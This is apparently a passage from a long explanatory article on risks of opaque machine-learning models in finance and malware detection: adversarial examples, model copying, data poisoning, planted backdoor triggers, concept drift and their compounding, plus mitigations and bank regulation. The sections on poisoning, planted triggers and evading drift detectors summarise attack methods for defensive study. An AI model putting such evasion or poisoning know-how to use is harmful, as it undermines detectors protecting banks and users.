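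The certificate's most important limit for hidden failures is that it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A network that diagnoses disease from the lettering on a scan can be certifiably stable and still wrong, so a certificate can't replace knowing what the network relies on.

For a linear model, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is |score| / ‖w‖, which gives an exact robustness certificate without adding noise. This is a convenience of readable models, although the distance may still be very short.

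### How well defences work

Adversarial training lowered the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit-recognition network under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise to the training images barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Adversarial training also slightly reduced errors on ordinary images, from 0.94% to about 0.8%. Tsipras and colleagues later found that this improvement appears mainly when training data is scarce, and that with more data adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

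The 17.9% is an early figure for small images and a single-step attack, so it is weak evidence of how today's image classifiers would do against stronger attacks. Tsipras and colleagues note that other researchers broke many proposed defences soon after publication. Cohen and colleagues warn that a defence can protect a system only against a limited number of attacks. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against a better attacker.

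Robustness is harder to define for language models, whose inputs are tokens (words and pieces of words) instead of pixels. An attacker adds or replaces tokens, and there is no natural equivalent of changing each pixel value by 0.01. Llama 3, an open-weight language model, has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, so ten added tokens can form about 10⁵¹ sequences, far too many to test one by one.

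Stevinson and colleagues cite the small Llama 3 model as a sign of how common superposition is. The model has 4,096 internal dimensions, so it has to represent its 128,000 possible next tokens with overlapping directions. The mechanism might therefore matter for language models, but the experiments on attacks and superposition described above used toy networks and image classifiers, and did not measure how easy it is to attack a current language model.

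### Secrecy, copies and explanations

Keeping a model's weights secret makes attacks harder. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient for an image in one pass. Without the weights, the attacker could estimate it by changing one pixel value at a time and watching the output, but this takes about 150,000 queries for the image above. The owner has a fair chance of noticing that many queries and can limit them.

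Attackers can often avoid most of the queries, because adversarial examples made for one model frequently work on another. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples made for it and 40.9% of those made for an adversarially trained network. Keeping the ordinary network secret would therefore have roughly halved the attacker's success rate.

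Tsipras and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer because separate models learn the same weak patterns from similar data. Stevinson and colleagues measured how much transfer depends on the data. When the inputs were unrelated to one another, networks with different random seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when pairs of inputs were related, and to 98% when the relations fixed the whole arrangement of features. Keeping its weights secret may therefore do little to protect a bank if its rivals can train on the same market history.

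Readable models are usually the easiest to copy. A linear model with n inputs has n weights and a constant, so n + 1 well-chosen queries recover it exactly if it returns its score. A trader who uses Black–Scholes with one secret estimate of volatility reveals that estimate with a single quote. In the earlier example, a price of 8.36 implies a volatility of 21%. Copying a network accurately takes far more queries, although a rough copy may be enough to make adversarial examples.

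Cohen and colleagues give another example of a simple model helping a rival. The classic Almgren–Chriss model for selling a large holding produces a fixed schedule of trades, which others in a thinly traded market may recognise and trade against. A neural network's randomness would arguably make the seller harder to predict, but Cohen and colleagues are unsure whether it would be enough.

Explanations can also help attackers. A gradient explanation of a single prediction by a linear model reveals all of the model's weights. Without it, an attacker would need a query for each weight. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that attackers can use heat maps to concentrate their changes on the most influential parts of an image. If a bank tells rejected applicants that their debt ratio was above 0.40, dishonest applicants learn which number to misstate, but withholding the explanation would leave honest applicants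 without guidance on what to improve. The bank can avoid this conflict when only its own staff need an explanation, by keeping it internal.

Unlike outsiders, a model's owner has full access to it. Staff can therefore run the same search for adversarial examples that an attacker would, before releasing the model and without understanding how it works. Opacity hinders this defence very little, but it is a greater handicap when staff do not know what kind of attack to search for.

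### Poisoning and planted triggers

Any model fitted to data is susceptible to poisoned data, although Cohen and colleagues' table lists handcrafted models as not susceptible. In the EPFL example, an attacker who adds one false training point at (2, 11) raises the straight line's slope from 2.25 to 3.5, which changes every prediction except the one at x = 0. A handcrafted option-pricing model is exposed in the same way if its user estimates volatility from quotes that a rival has manipulated.

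The line's owner has a good chance of noticing the attack, however, because the slope has visibly moved, the false point lies far from the others, and predictions are wrong for ordinary inputs. Poisoning can be much harder to notice in a neural network. The image network with 12 planted triggers lost only a little accuracy on clean images. It had enough parameters to learn a special rule for images with a smiley face and leave nearly all its other predictions unchanged, which a line with two parameters cannot do.

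The network is flexible enough for this attack to work, and the planted trigger is hard to find because the network is opaque. In a short scorecard, a smiley-face rule would need its own line, which any reviewer could question. In the network, neither routine tests nor the available tools for examining the internals could reliably reveal it. Of the attacks considered here, planted triggers show most clearly how opacity helps an attacker, because the owner has to search for a trigger that only the attacker knows.

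## How the three risks add to one another

A planted trigger does more harm to a network's owner the longer it goes unnoticed, and having to retrain the network every month gives attackers more chances to plant one. Cohen and colleagues do not define "compounded", so no one can test the claim until the term is defined exactly.

Two risks compound if their joint harm exceeds the sum of the harms each would do alone. Let H₀ be the yearly loss with neither risk, H₁ and H₂ the losses with one of them, and H₁₂ the loss with both. The excess is

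E = H₁₂ − H₁ − H₂ + H₀

The risks compound if their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and add if it equals that sum. The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum, because a detector that already misses every attack can't miss more of them when the data drifts.

Compounding is different from having a common cause. Superposition may make a network both hard to read and easy to attack, and a market crash may push the models of many firms towards the same outputs. Such causes make harms coincide, which makes the worst years worse but raises the average loss only if the risks also compound. Suppose that drift and an attack each occur in one year out of ten and each cost £200,000. The expected yearly loss is £40,000 whether they occur independently or always together. If they also do an extra £200,000 of damage when they coincide, the expected loss is £42,000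 when they are independent and £60,000 when they always coincide.

### A calculation with drift and opacity

Suppose each day of an unrepaired failure costs a firm £10,000, drift doubles the number of failures, and opacity triples the time people need to find and repair each one.

| | Failures a year | Days each lasts | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 10 | £200,000 |
| Drift | 4 | 10 | £400,000 |
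| Opacity | 2 | 30 | £600,000 |
| Both | 4 | 30 | £1,200,000 |

If the harms only added, the loss with both would be £800,000, so the excess is £400,000. In general, if drift multiplies the failures by a and opacity multiplies the days by b, the excess is H₀ · (a − 1) · (b − 1), which is positive whenever both factors are above 1.

The calculation is therefore not evidence that the risks compound, because that result follows from assuming that drift affects only the number of failures and opacity only their length. Both risks could instead lengthen failures, with drift adding 10 days because outcomes arrive late and opacity adding 20 because staff can't find the fault. Each risk alone would still cost what it did in the table, but together they would lead to two failures of 40 days, costing £800,000 with no excess. The cost of each risk alone is therefore not enough to predict their combined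 cost.

The joint loss can also be smaller than simple addition would give, because drift sometimes makes failures easy to notice, as it did for airline forecasts in April 2020. If opacity lengthens such failures only from 10 days to 15, the joint loss is £600,000, compared with £800,000 by addition.

An opponent can push the result the other way, because a weakness tends to cost more per day as more people learn to exploit it. If a failure costs £1,000 times the square of its length in days, a 10-day failure still costs £100,000 but a 30-day failure costs £900,000. The yearly cost is then £1.8 million with opacity alone and £3.6 million with both risks, whereas adding their separate effects would give £2 million.

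### Drift caused by opponents

Fraud and malware detection are natural places to look for the three risks compounding, because the people the model is meant to catch have a reason to change the data. Cohen and colleagues mention fraud but give no measurements, whereas malware researchers have published many.

*Trident* (2026) cites research reporting that some malware developers run early versions of their programs through public scanning tools and revise them until no tool raises an alarm. These revisions cause drift toward a detector's weak spots, which ordinary drift would hit only by chance. Suppose a detector passes every program with a certain pattern of features, because only 20 of the 1,000 programs that had it were malicious. If malware developers then give another 400 programs the same pattern, the malicious share of programs with that pattern rises from 2% to 30%. This change is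 both concept drift and an attack, so a firm that adds up its "drift losses" and "attack losses" may count the same malware twice.

Malware changes quickly. In the 2024 Windows malware used in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), 27% to 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before, though some of these may have been old families returning.

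Developers can overlook the resulting decay if they test a detector badly. *TESSERACT* (2018) explains that many researchers mixed old and new programs before splitting them into training and test sets. The test set then contained close relatives of malware in the training set. If the harmless programs came from a different period than the malware, the classifier might only have learned to tell the periods apart. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), proposes scoring a classifier by the area under the curve of its performance over time.

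*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used a measure of this kind to test seven Android malware detectors over three years. Performance is the F1 score, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. It reaches 100 only if both shares are 100%. The last row averages the paper's figures for four deep networks.

| Detector, never updated | First month | Over three years |
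|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 81.7 | 25.8 |
| Linear model designed to resist evasion | 78.7 | 24.7 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 83.3 | 23.5 |
| Deep networks | 79.9 | 28.3 |

The linear models decayed at least as much as the networks. They were also no harder to evade, because attacks with full access to an undefended detector succeeded 99.9% of the time on average across all seven detectors. So readability did little or nothing to reduce the number of failures. However, a linear malware detector is only partly readable. Its inputs have names, such as the permissions a program requests, but there are too many for anyone to follow a prediction by hand.

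Readability may still help people find out what went wrong. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) traced most of a linear detector's decay to roughly 100 features, and the researchers then retrained it with limits on those features' weights. An analyst can read a list of 100 named features in about an hour and ask which ones malware authors have stopped using.

Owners of networks have to rely on explanation methods for this. *LAMDA* (2025) presents a dataset of over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and uses Shapley values to study how feature importance shifts as malware evolves. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) describes drifted samples in terms of malicious behaviours that analysts can recognise, and uses these explanations to guide the update. Both approaches might shorten repairs,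 but showing that opacity multiplies the harm of drift would require measuring how many days repairs take analysts with and without such help.

### Alarms with several possible causes

A drift alarm may mean that the world has changed, that the data feed has broken or that somebody is tampering with the data. A firm should retrain on the new data in the first case, repair the feed in the second and keep the new data away from the model in the third.

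Many systems respond to every alarm the same way. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares detectors that are never updated, retrained on a fixed schedule, or retrained only after an alarm. The third policy saves work, but it lets anyone who can trigger the alarm start a retraining run. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that an opponent can force unnecessary adaptation this way. An opponent can also add false data during a real change, which slows the model's adjustment.

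Even researchers working with historical data have difficulty telling the causes apart. *TIF* (2025) calls the causes of malware drift "largely unobservable". It splits programs by date and measures the decay, which doesn't show whether new software, new malware families or a different mix of app markets produced it.

Opacity could make it cheaper for a firm to retrain a model at once than to find out what set off an alarm. Suppose that 70% of a firm's alarms come from ordinary drift, 20% from faults in the data feed and 10% from attacks. Retraining at once costs nothing extra after ordinary drift, £50,000 if it builds faulty data into the model and £400,000 if it builds in an attacker's data, so the expected cost is £50,000 per alarm. The firm can instead investigate first, at £10,000 a day, and be certain of the cause. If staff can read the model and need two days, investigating costs £20,000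 and is the better choice. If the model is opaque and they need six days, investigating costs £60,000, so they do better to retrain without knowing the cause. The firm then expects to lose £30,000 more per alarm than it would with a readable model.

If attacks were impossible, and the probabilities were 80% for ordinary drift and 20% for a fault, immediate retraining would cost £10,000 on average. That is cheaper than investigating either model, so opacity would add no cost. In this example, opacity therefore adds cost only because attacks are possible. The example assumes that reading a model shortens the investigation from six days to two. This is plausible for the linear detector with its 100 unstable features, but it is still a guess.

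Mistaking an attack for drift can also help the model's owner. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied malware classifiers that work alongside a drift detector. Analysts inspected the 500 programs the detector ranked as most unusual, about 8% of a month's programs in one dataset and 12% in the other. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the detector did not rank it among those 500.

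Heavier modification of the malware generally worked better against the classifier alone, and in some set-ups it succeeded every time. When one type of drift detector was added, heavier modification could lower the success rate because the altered programs no longer resembled anything in the training data, but it could still be effective against another type.

The ambiguous alarm did no harm here, because an analyst who inspects a program will block it whether it looks odd because of an attack or because malware has evolved. Ambiguity is more dangerous when an alarm automatically triggers retraining.

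### Retraining on data that an opponent has influenced

Malware detectors need retraining, even though it gives opponents a chance to poison the training data. When McFadden and colleagues retrained their detectors every month with 400 newly labelled programs, the average three-year score rose from 26.7 to 49.8.

Each update also lets in new data, some of it from attackers. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) warns that a detector may learn to misclassify programs even if analysts label every one correctly. Methods of this kind ask analysts to label the programs the detector would learn most from, so an attacker can submit programs designed to be chosen. These can gradually shift the boundary between malicious and harmless until the detector classifies other malware as harmless. The paper calls defence against this an open problem.

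The labels may be wrong as well. Many firms and researchers take them from the pooled verdicts of antivirus programs. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) reports that attackers can manipulate those verdicts, and that there are far too many to check by hand.

Drift and poisoning compound here because an opponent's misleading programs can do harm only if the owner retrains. The owner needs to retrain only because of drift, so all the harm from poisoning counts as excess. The argument applies equally to a linear detector and a network, so it does not depend on opacity.

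The size of the excess remains unclear. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding more poisoned programs to the training data sometimes made the attack less successful, because the retrained drift detector learned to place programs with the trigger further from ordinary harmless ones. This happened even though the researchers assumed that the attacker supplied all the newly added programs, which should favour the attack. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* also cites earlier work in which selective labelling helped to limit poisoning.

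Opacity may make a poisoned update harder to detect. The owner of a scorecard can compare the old and new versions line by line and question any weight that has changed a lot. Retraining a network changes most of its weights, and a person can interpret few of the changes. The network's owner can instead compare the outputs of the two versions, which will expose a general decline in performance but probably not a planted trigger.

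### Robustness measured before the data changed

Before releasing a detector, its owner may harden it through adversarial training and measure how well it resists attack. That measurement applies to one version of the model and one period's data. McFadden and colleagues tested how that resistance changed over the next three years. In their table, "attack success" is the share of malware that evaded detection when the attacker had full access to the original detector.

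| Treatment of the detector | Three-year F1 score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardening before release | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardening before release, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardening repeated with the monthly updates | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Hardening a detector against attacks did almost nothing to protect it from drift, and updating it did almost nothing to stop attacks. Ordinary updates also removed part of a hardened detector's protection. An owner who still relied on the pre-release test would expect one attack in a thousand to succeed, but about one in five did. Repeating the hardening solved most of this problem and didn't require anyone to understand how the detectors worked.

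These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attack methods stayed the same for three years. In a separate experiment, the researchers hardened detectors using half of the available ways to modify malware. Attacks limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but attacks using all the available modifications succeeded 91.3%.

In a network that regularly adapts to new malware, Li, Akil and Bertino also found that hardening against either of two attacks did not reliably protect against the other. In the first attack, the attacker could adjust the numbers fed into the network. In the second, the attacker had to modify real, working programs. Without hardening, the network failed every time under the first attack and 13% of the time under the second. The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because the adjusted numbers may not correspond to any program that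 runs.

The best data for calculating an excess directly comes from image classifiers. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 hardened models on familiar and changed images, with and without attacks. For small photographs in ten classes, the changes included newly collected pictures and 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. The table gives the accuracy of four models, identified by their rank for robustness on familiar images. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show how many points of accuracy each model would lose if the harms from changed images and attacks simply added together, and how many it actually lost.

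| Rank | Familiar images | Changed images | Attack | Both | Loss if harms added | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% | 39.7 | 48.8 |
| 22 | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% | 45.9 | 53.0 |
| 76 | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| 111 | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% | 58.4 | 58.0 |

Under drift and attack together, the most robust of the four models lost 9.1 points more accuracy than the sum of its losses from each alone, so the two risks compounded. In the least robust model, the two losses only added up. That model still had the lowest accuracy under attack on changed images, so the lack of compounding is not a reason for an owner to prefer it.

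A simple model of margins would explain the pattern. Suppose a classifier errs when its margin, the right answer's lead over the next-best answer, falls below zero. The change in the images lowers the margin by 0.4, and an attack lowers it by 0.5. An image with a margin of 0.8 is still classified correctly under either one alone but not under both. An image with a margin of 0.3 is misclassified under either, so both together do no more damage. If margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error rates are 40%, 50% and 90%, and the harms add exactly. The harms compound, exceeding their sum, when more images have middling margins than small ones, as one would expect of a robust model. A fragile model has many images with small margins, which either harm alone would cause it to misclassify.

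Whether drift and attacks compound each other depends on where the cases lie. An owner can measure this by testing the model, without understanding how it works internally. The benchmark includes only neural networks, so its results can't show whether interpretable classifiers behave differently.

Li, Wang and colleagues found that a model's robustness on familiar images still strongly predicted its robustness on changed ones, but there were exceptions. One model fell from 22nd to 57th place once the researchers included changed images and unfamiliar attacks, mainly because its robustness collapsed on noisy images. On average, models trained on these small photographs lost 18 points of robustness when the images changed.

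*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) reports more favourable results. When models were trained on several kinds of image, their robustness carried over to a kind they had never seen, including in a medical application. The difference may be partly due to training, since each model in the benchmark had learned from only one source. The paper also found that the visual similarity between old and new images was a poor guide to how much robustness carried over. An owner therefore can't safely judge by eye whether a robustness test still holds and has to repeat it on recent data.

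### The missing experiment on opacity

None of these studies varies opacity while holding everything else fixed. The comparison of linear detectors with deep networks comes closest, but those models also differ in flexibility, and the study measured how much they decayed, not how long people took to notice or repair it. The claim that opacity compounds with drift or attack is therefore an inference. It relies on a formula that multiplies the number of failures by their length, and on the plausible belief that people take longer to find and fix faults in a model they can't read.

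Researchers could test this by giving some teams a short scorecard of yes-or-no questions and others a neural network that reproduces the scorecard exactly, along with all its weights. Half of each group would work with stable data containing a few faults, and the other half with data that also drifts. The researchers would record each team's losses until it had found and repaired the failures, then calculate E directly from the four groups' average losses. Any difference between the scorecard teams and the network teams would come from opacity, because the two models' outputs would be identical until somebody changed them. The result would apply only to small models, since nobody can write out a large image or language model as a scorecard.

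## Replacing, constraining or monitoring an opaque model

Firms have to decide what to do about opaque models before anyone runs that experiment. They can replace the model with one people can understand, constrain it so it cannot make certain errors, or keep it and monitor it closely.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should use inherently interpretable models, whose structure is itself the explanation, rather than black-box models with explanations added afterwards. One of her reasons was that an explanation matching a black-box model on every input would be an equivalent model, so the owner could use it instead of the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about some inputs, and its users don't know which. An explanation that agrees with a lender's model on 90%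 of applicants misdescribes 1,000 of every 10,000 decisions.

This counts against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower finding can be entirely correct, for example that adding asthma to a particular patient's record lowers a network's predicted risk for that patient.

Rudin also claimed that complex models often predict no better than simple ones on well-prepared tables of meaningful, named features. In her best-known example, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as the COMPAS score. She expects such matches to be common because of the Rashomon effect. When many models are equally accurate, at least one is probably readable, though finding it may take a lot of computing.

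Cohen and colleagues disagree, writing that interpretable models generally give up some performance and that firms which care mainly about performance will need ways to explain black-box models instead. Regulators are divided too. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), cites the European Banking Authority for the trade-off and a Canadian report for the view that complex models are not always more accurate.

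Replacing an opaque model with a readable one can be worthwhile even if accuracy falls. Suppose a network errs in 5% of 100,000 decisions a year and a scorecard in 6%, and each error costs £200. The scorecard's 1,000 extra errors cost £200,000 a year. Replacing the network is worthwhile if the scorecard's readability saves more than that by preventing or shortening hidden failures. Nobody has measured that saving, so people usually argue about accuracy alone.

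### A hedging network against simple rules

Ruf and Wang's *Hedging with linear regressions and neural networks* directly compares the two methods for hedging options. They trained a small network called HedgeNet to choose how many shares to hold against an option. Training minimised the average squared hedging error, the squared gap between the value of the hedge and the value of the option one period later. They used options on the S&P 500 from 2010 to mid-2019 and on the Euro Stoxx 50 from 2016 to mid-2018.

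The competitors were linear regressions such as

δ = a·δ_BS + b·vega + c·vanna

where δ_BS is the Black–Scholes hedge, vega is the sensitivity of the option's price to volatility, and vanna is the sensitivity of the Black–Scholes hedge to volatility. The network clearly beat the plain Black–Scholes hedge. But the regressions, which cut the squared error by about 15% to 20%, did as well as the network or better.

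The reason is that volatility tends to fall when share prices rise. A call option gains value from the higher share price but loses some from the lower volatility, so its seller needs fewer shares as a hedge than the Black–Scholes formula gives. The seller of a put option, which gives the right to sell, needs a larger hedge than the formula gives. Ruf and Wang turned this into a fixed rule that multiplies the Black–Scholes hedge by 0.9 for calls and 1.1 for puts. In the earlier example, the hedge for the call would fall from 0.54 shares to 0.49.

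Cohen and colleagues, citing the 2020 preprint, report that this rule beat 14 of 16 models with one-day rebalancing, including all the supervised networks, and every model with two-day rebalancing. In the published version, however, Ruf and Wang write that the rule does very well but worse than the regressions. Both versions support the conclusion that the networks did not beat simple competitors.

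Ruf and Wang were at first satisfied with their black-box network. They thought of the regressions, a readable replacement for it, only when they investigated what it had learned.

The tests covered one period at a time and left out transaction costs. Cohen and colleagues warn that the results don't extend directly to a large basket of options. They think a network that learns to trade over an option's whole life, with costs included, could do better. A bank with thousands of contracts and significant trading costs can't conclude from this study that a multiplier of 0.9 is enough.

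The regressions also gave a visible sign of possible market changes and were less sensitive to how the researchers cleaned the data. Errors were large in test periods that included the market falls of 2015–16 and February 2018, and some of the regression's coefficients jumped once those periods entered the training data. A risk manager can see such a jump and investigate what changed, whereas a retrained network gives no comparable sign. When Ruf and Wang loosened a cleaning rule to accept closing prices up to 30 minutes late instead of 6, the Euro Stoxx sample grew from 0.6 to 1.4 million cases, many of them in rarely traded options. The leading regression's improvement over Black–Scholes changed by less than one percentage point, while the networks lost up to 6% of performance relative to Black–Scholes.

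A regression can still go out of date, because its coefficients describe how prices and volatility moved together in the past. If that relation changes, the hedge will be wrong. Replacing an opaque model with a readable rule also does little against opponents, who can easily copy and predict the rule.

### Recent comparisons on other tables

The evidence is more mixed elsewhere. In 2025 Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model, the readable type that Caruana's team used for pneumonia, with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This supports Rudin, although additive models could roughly match the other methods overall and still be substantially less accurate on some datasets.

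Deep learning has since become more competitive with tree-based methods on tables. In January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, in *Nature*. They trained it on millions of artificial datasets, and it can use a table of labelled cases to make predictions for new cases without further training. They reported that it beat carefully tuned sets of decision trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In TabArena, a benchmark from the same year, foundation models also did best on smaller datasets, while tree-based methods remained strong in general.

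Readable models had their best results on small tables of medical or financial records, so a firm may give up more accuracy by choosing one now than when Rudin wrote. How much more depends on the gap between opaque models and a good additive model on the firm's own data, which a ranking of methods doesn't show.

A model of this kind also changes the three risks. Its owner can respond to drift within minutes by replacing the table of labelled cases, but an attacker who can add rows to that table can influence predictions just as quickly. The model also has no weights fitted to the bank's own customers for anyone to examine.

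Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest handling the dispute by requiring developers to justify a complex model with evidence of how much it improves on simpler challengers in a variety of scenarios. A bank could fit the most accurate black-box model it can find and an additive model to the same data, then use the additive one if the black box's extra accuracy is worth less than the expected savings from the additive model's readability.

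### Building knowledge into a network

A firm that wants to keep a network can constrain it with things people already know. Cohen and colleagues call the results hybrid models.

One kind of hybrid model takes most of its answer from a handcrafted formula and trains a network on what the formula leaves out. In *Enhancing Black-Scholes Delta Hedging via Deep Learning*, Qiao and Wan (2024) trained networks to learn the difference between the best hedge and the Black–Scholes hedge. This difference is easier to learn than the hedge itself because it varies more smoothly. They report significant improvements on ten years of S&P 500 data. Ruf and Wang had tried a similar correction with HedgeNet and found that it didn't help. The results may differ because the networks and tests differed. Beating Black–Scholes is not enough to justify the network, because a regression with three coefficients also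 does so.

This design makes some errors easier to notice. If the formula gives 0.54 and the network adds −0.05, a reviewer can see that the opaque part contributes little. A correction of −0.40 would stand out, even though nobody could explain how the network arrived at it.

Other hybrid models restrict the shape of the network's output. For call options with three equally spaced strikes, prices that leave no room for arbitrage must satisfy

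C(K₁) − 2·C(K₂) + C(K₃) ≥ 0

A network might price call options with strikes of 95, 100 and 105 at 10.5, 8.5 and 5.9. A trader could then buy one option at each outer strike for a total of 16.4 and sell two at the middle strike for 17. The trader receives 0.6 immediately and cannot lose money later, since the combination pays between 0 and 5 depending on the final share price. Black–Scholes would price the middle option at 7.97, which removes this riskless profit.

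Developers can impose this condition through a penalty or through the network's architecture. A penalty adds a term such as λ·max(0, 2·C(K₂) − C(K₁) − C(K₃))² to the loss to discourage violations during training. It works only for the strikes and market conditions that come up in training. An architectural constraint holds for every input, including those nobody has tried, which is a rare guarantee for a network. For example, if none of a network's weights is negative and every unit applies an increasing function, raising an input can never lower the output.

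Constraints work best against known attacks. For example, a no-arbitrage constraint across strikes stops traders from exploiting inconsistent quotes from separately trained pricing models, but it has no effect on many other attacks, such as placing orders to mislead the model.

A constraint prevents a hidden failure only if someone has anticipated that failure. For example, developers could have forced the pneumonia network never to treat asthma as lowering risk, but they would first have had to suspect that it might do so.

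How reliable a constraint is under drift depends on the reasoning behind it. Most shape constraints should outlast a change in market conditions, which is an advantage over patterns learned from data. But the arbitrage relations that failed in 2007–08 would have been harmful as constraints. Training data can also conflict with a constraint. Cohen and colleagues point out that old option prices often contain arbitrage that was never available, for instance because somebody recorded an outdated quote as live, and that a trading system could learn to exploit it. They recommend repairing such data before training. They also warn that adding constraints makes it harder for gradient descent to find a good solution.

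### Networks whose errors show up in the arithmetic

If a network only speeds up a calculation, staff can repeat some of its answers by a slower method. A technique that Cohen and colleagues describe goes further and makes the final price correct on average even if the network is poor. The bank simulates n possible futures for the share and calculates

price ≈ (1/n) · Σ (payoffᵢ − gainᵢ)

Here payoffᵢ is what the option pays in simulation i, and gainᵢ is what a trader would earn there by following the network's hedge. When the interest rate is zero, analysts set up a pricing simulation so that no trading strategy makes or loses money on average. Subtracting the gains therefore leaves the expected price unchanged, whatever hedge the network outputs.

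A good hedge makes the estimate far more precise, because its gains cancel most of the variation in the payoffs. The payoffs in the earlier option example have a standard deviation of about 13, so 10,000 simulations without a hedge give a standard error of 0.13. If the network's hedge cuts that standard deviation by 90%, the standard error falls to 0.013. If the network is bad, the bank gets a wide confidence interval instead of a wrong price, and staff can see something is wrong without understanding the network.

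The protection covers only the calculation. If the bank simulates the share with a volatility of 20% and the true volatility is 30%, the price will be wrong even though the calculation is precise.

### Running a simple model alongside

Many opaque models have no exact answer to check against. For these, Cohen and colleagues suggest running handcrafted strategies in parallel as controls and studying cases where their performance differs significantly from the model's. This is easy in hedging, because each day's prices show how well both did. A lender's outcomes arrive late, so it has to compare the model's decisions with the control's instead.

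Suppose a network makes the right yes-or-no decision 95% of the time and a scorecard 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14% of cases. If staff review every disagreement, they will see 90% of the network's errors, but the network will have been right in about two-thirds of the cases they review.

Models fitted to the same data usually share some errors. If both models are wrong on the same 3% of cases, they disagree in only 9% of cases, and the reviewers see 40% of the network's errors. The control is more useful when it relies on different data or assumptions. A simple forecast based on 2019 bookings would not have revealed the errors of the airlines' networks in April 2020.

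A change in the rate of disagreement is a warning of drift, but it doesn't identify the model at fault. With independent errors, disagreement rises from 14% to 30% if either the network's accuracy falls to 75% or the scorecard's falls to about 72%. A readable scorecard helps here because staff can see that it rejected an applicant for, say, a high debt ratio, and can then vary that input in the network. The comparison gives them a specific suspicion to test, which the owner of an opaque model usually lacks.

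Comparing the network with a separately built scorecard can also expose some attacks. If an attacker has planted a trigger in the network, the scorecard won't respond to it, so the two models will disagree when the attacker uses it. By then the attack is under way, but staff can still stop it if they review the case before acting.

### Fallback rules and the cost of recalibration

A firm should decide beforehand what to do when the models diverge. For instance, a bank might follow the network's hedge only if it is within 0.15 shares of the Black–Scholes hedge, and otherwise use Black–Scholes. If the share price then moves by 10, following the network can cost at most 1.5 per option more than following the formula, so the bank has limited its extra loss without knowing how the network works.

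The rule limits how far the network can depart from a formula that may do badly in a crisis. It also overrides the network's largest departures from the formula, including those where the network has found something valuable. An opponent who learns how to push the network past the limit can force the bank back to a strategy that everyone can predict.

After a lasting change in the market, the bank has to recalibrate, meaning refit the model to recent data. Cohen and colleagues note that cost and regulation may rule out doing this continuously. Suppose each recalibration costs C, and the daily loss from an outdated model starts at zero and grows by g every day. If the firm recalibrates every T days, its average daily cost is

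C/T + g·T/2

which is lowest at T = √(2C/g). With C = £50,000 and g = £100, the best interval is about 32 days and the average cost is about £3,200 a day. If validating an opaque model takes so much work that each recalibration costs £200,000, the best interval is 63 days and the average cost doubles. Opacity can therefore make it rational to use an older model, which adds to the losses from drift.

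Computing is often the smaller part of the work of updating a model. Ruf and Wang needed about ten hours on an ordinary graphics card to train and run one network design for 14 periods, or about 43 minutes per period. Checking and approving the new version is likely to take much longer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that existing rules on model changes don't make clear what counts as a change when a model updates itself on new data.

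### Rules for banks in Britain and the United States

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) issued its model-risk principles, SS1/23, in May 2023. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the PRA defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and treats a lack of it as one source of complexity. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, and a higher rating brings more frequent and intensive checks. Banks must also make sure users understand a model's merits and limitations. The principles don't ban opaque models, but tell banks to have measures ready for models that perform poorly, such as adjusting the outputs or restricting their use.

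Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that risk ratings of this kind require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. National rules also differ on models bought from outside suppliers. A bank in the United Arab Emirates must treat such a model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it, while Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best available information.

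In the United States, the main guidance on model risk at banks was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, until three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the change, lists testing, monitoring, and validation of a model's conceptual soundness among the features of good practice. But the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

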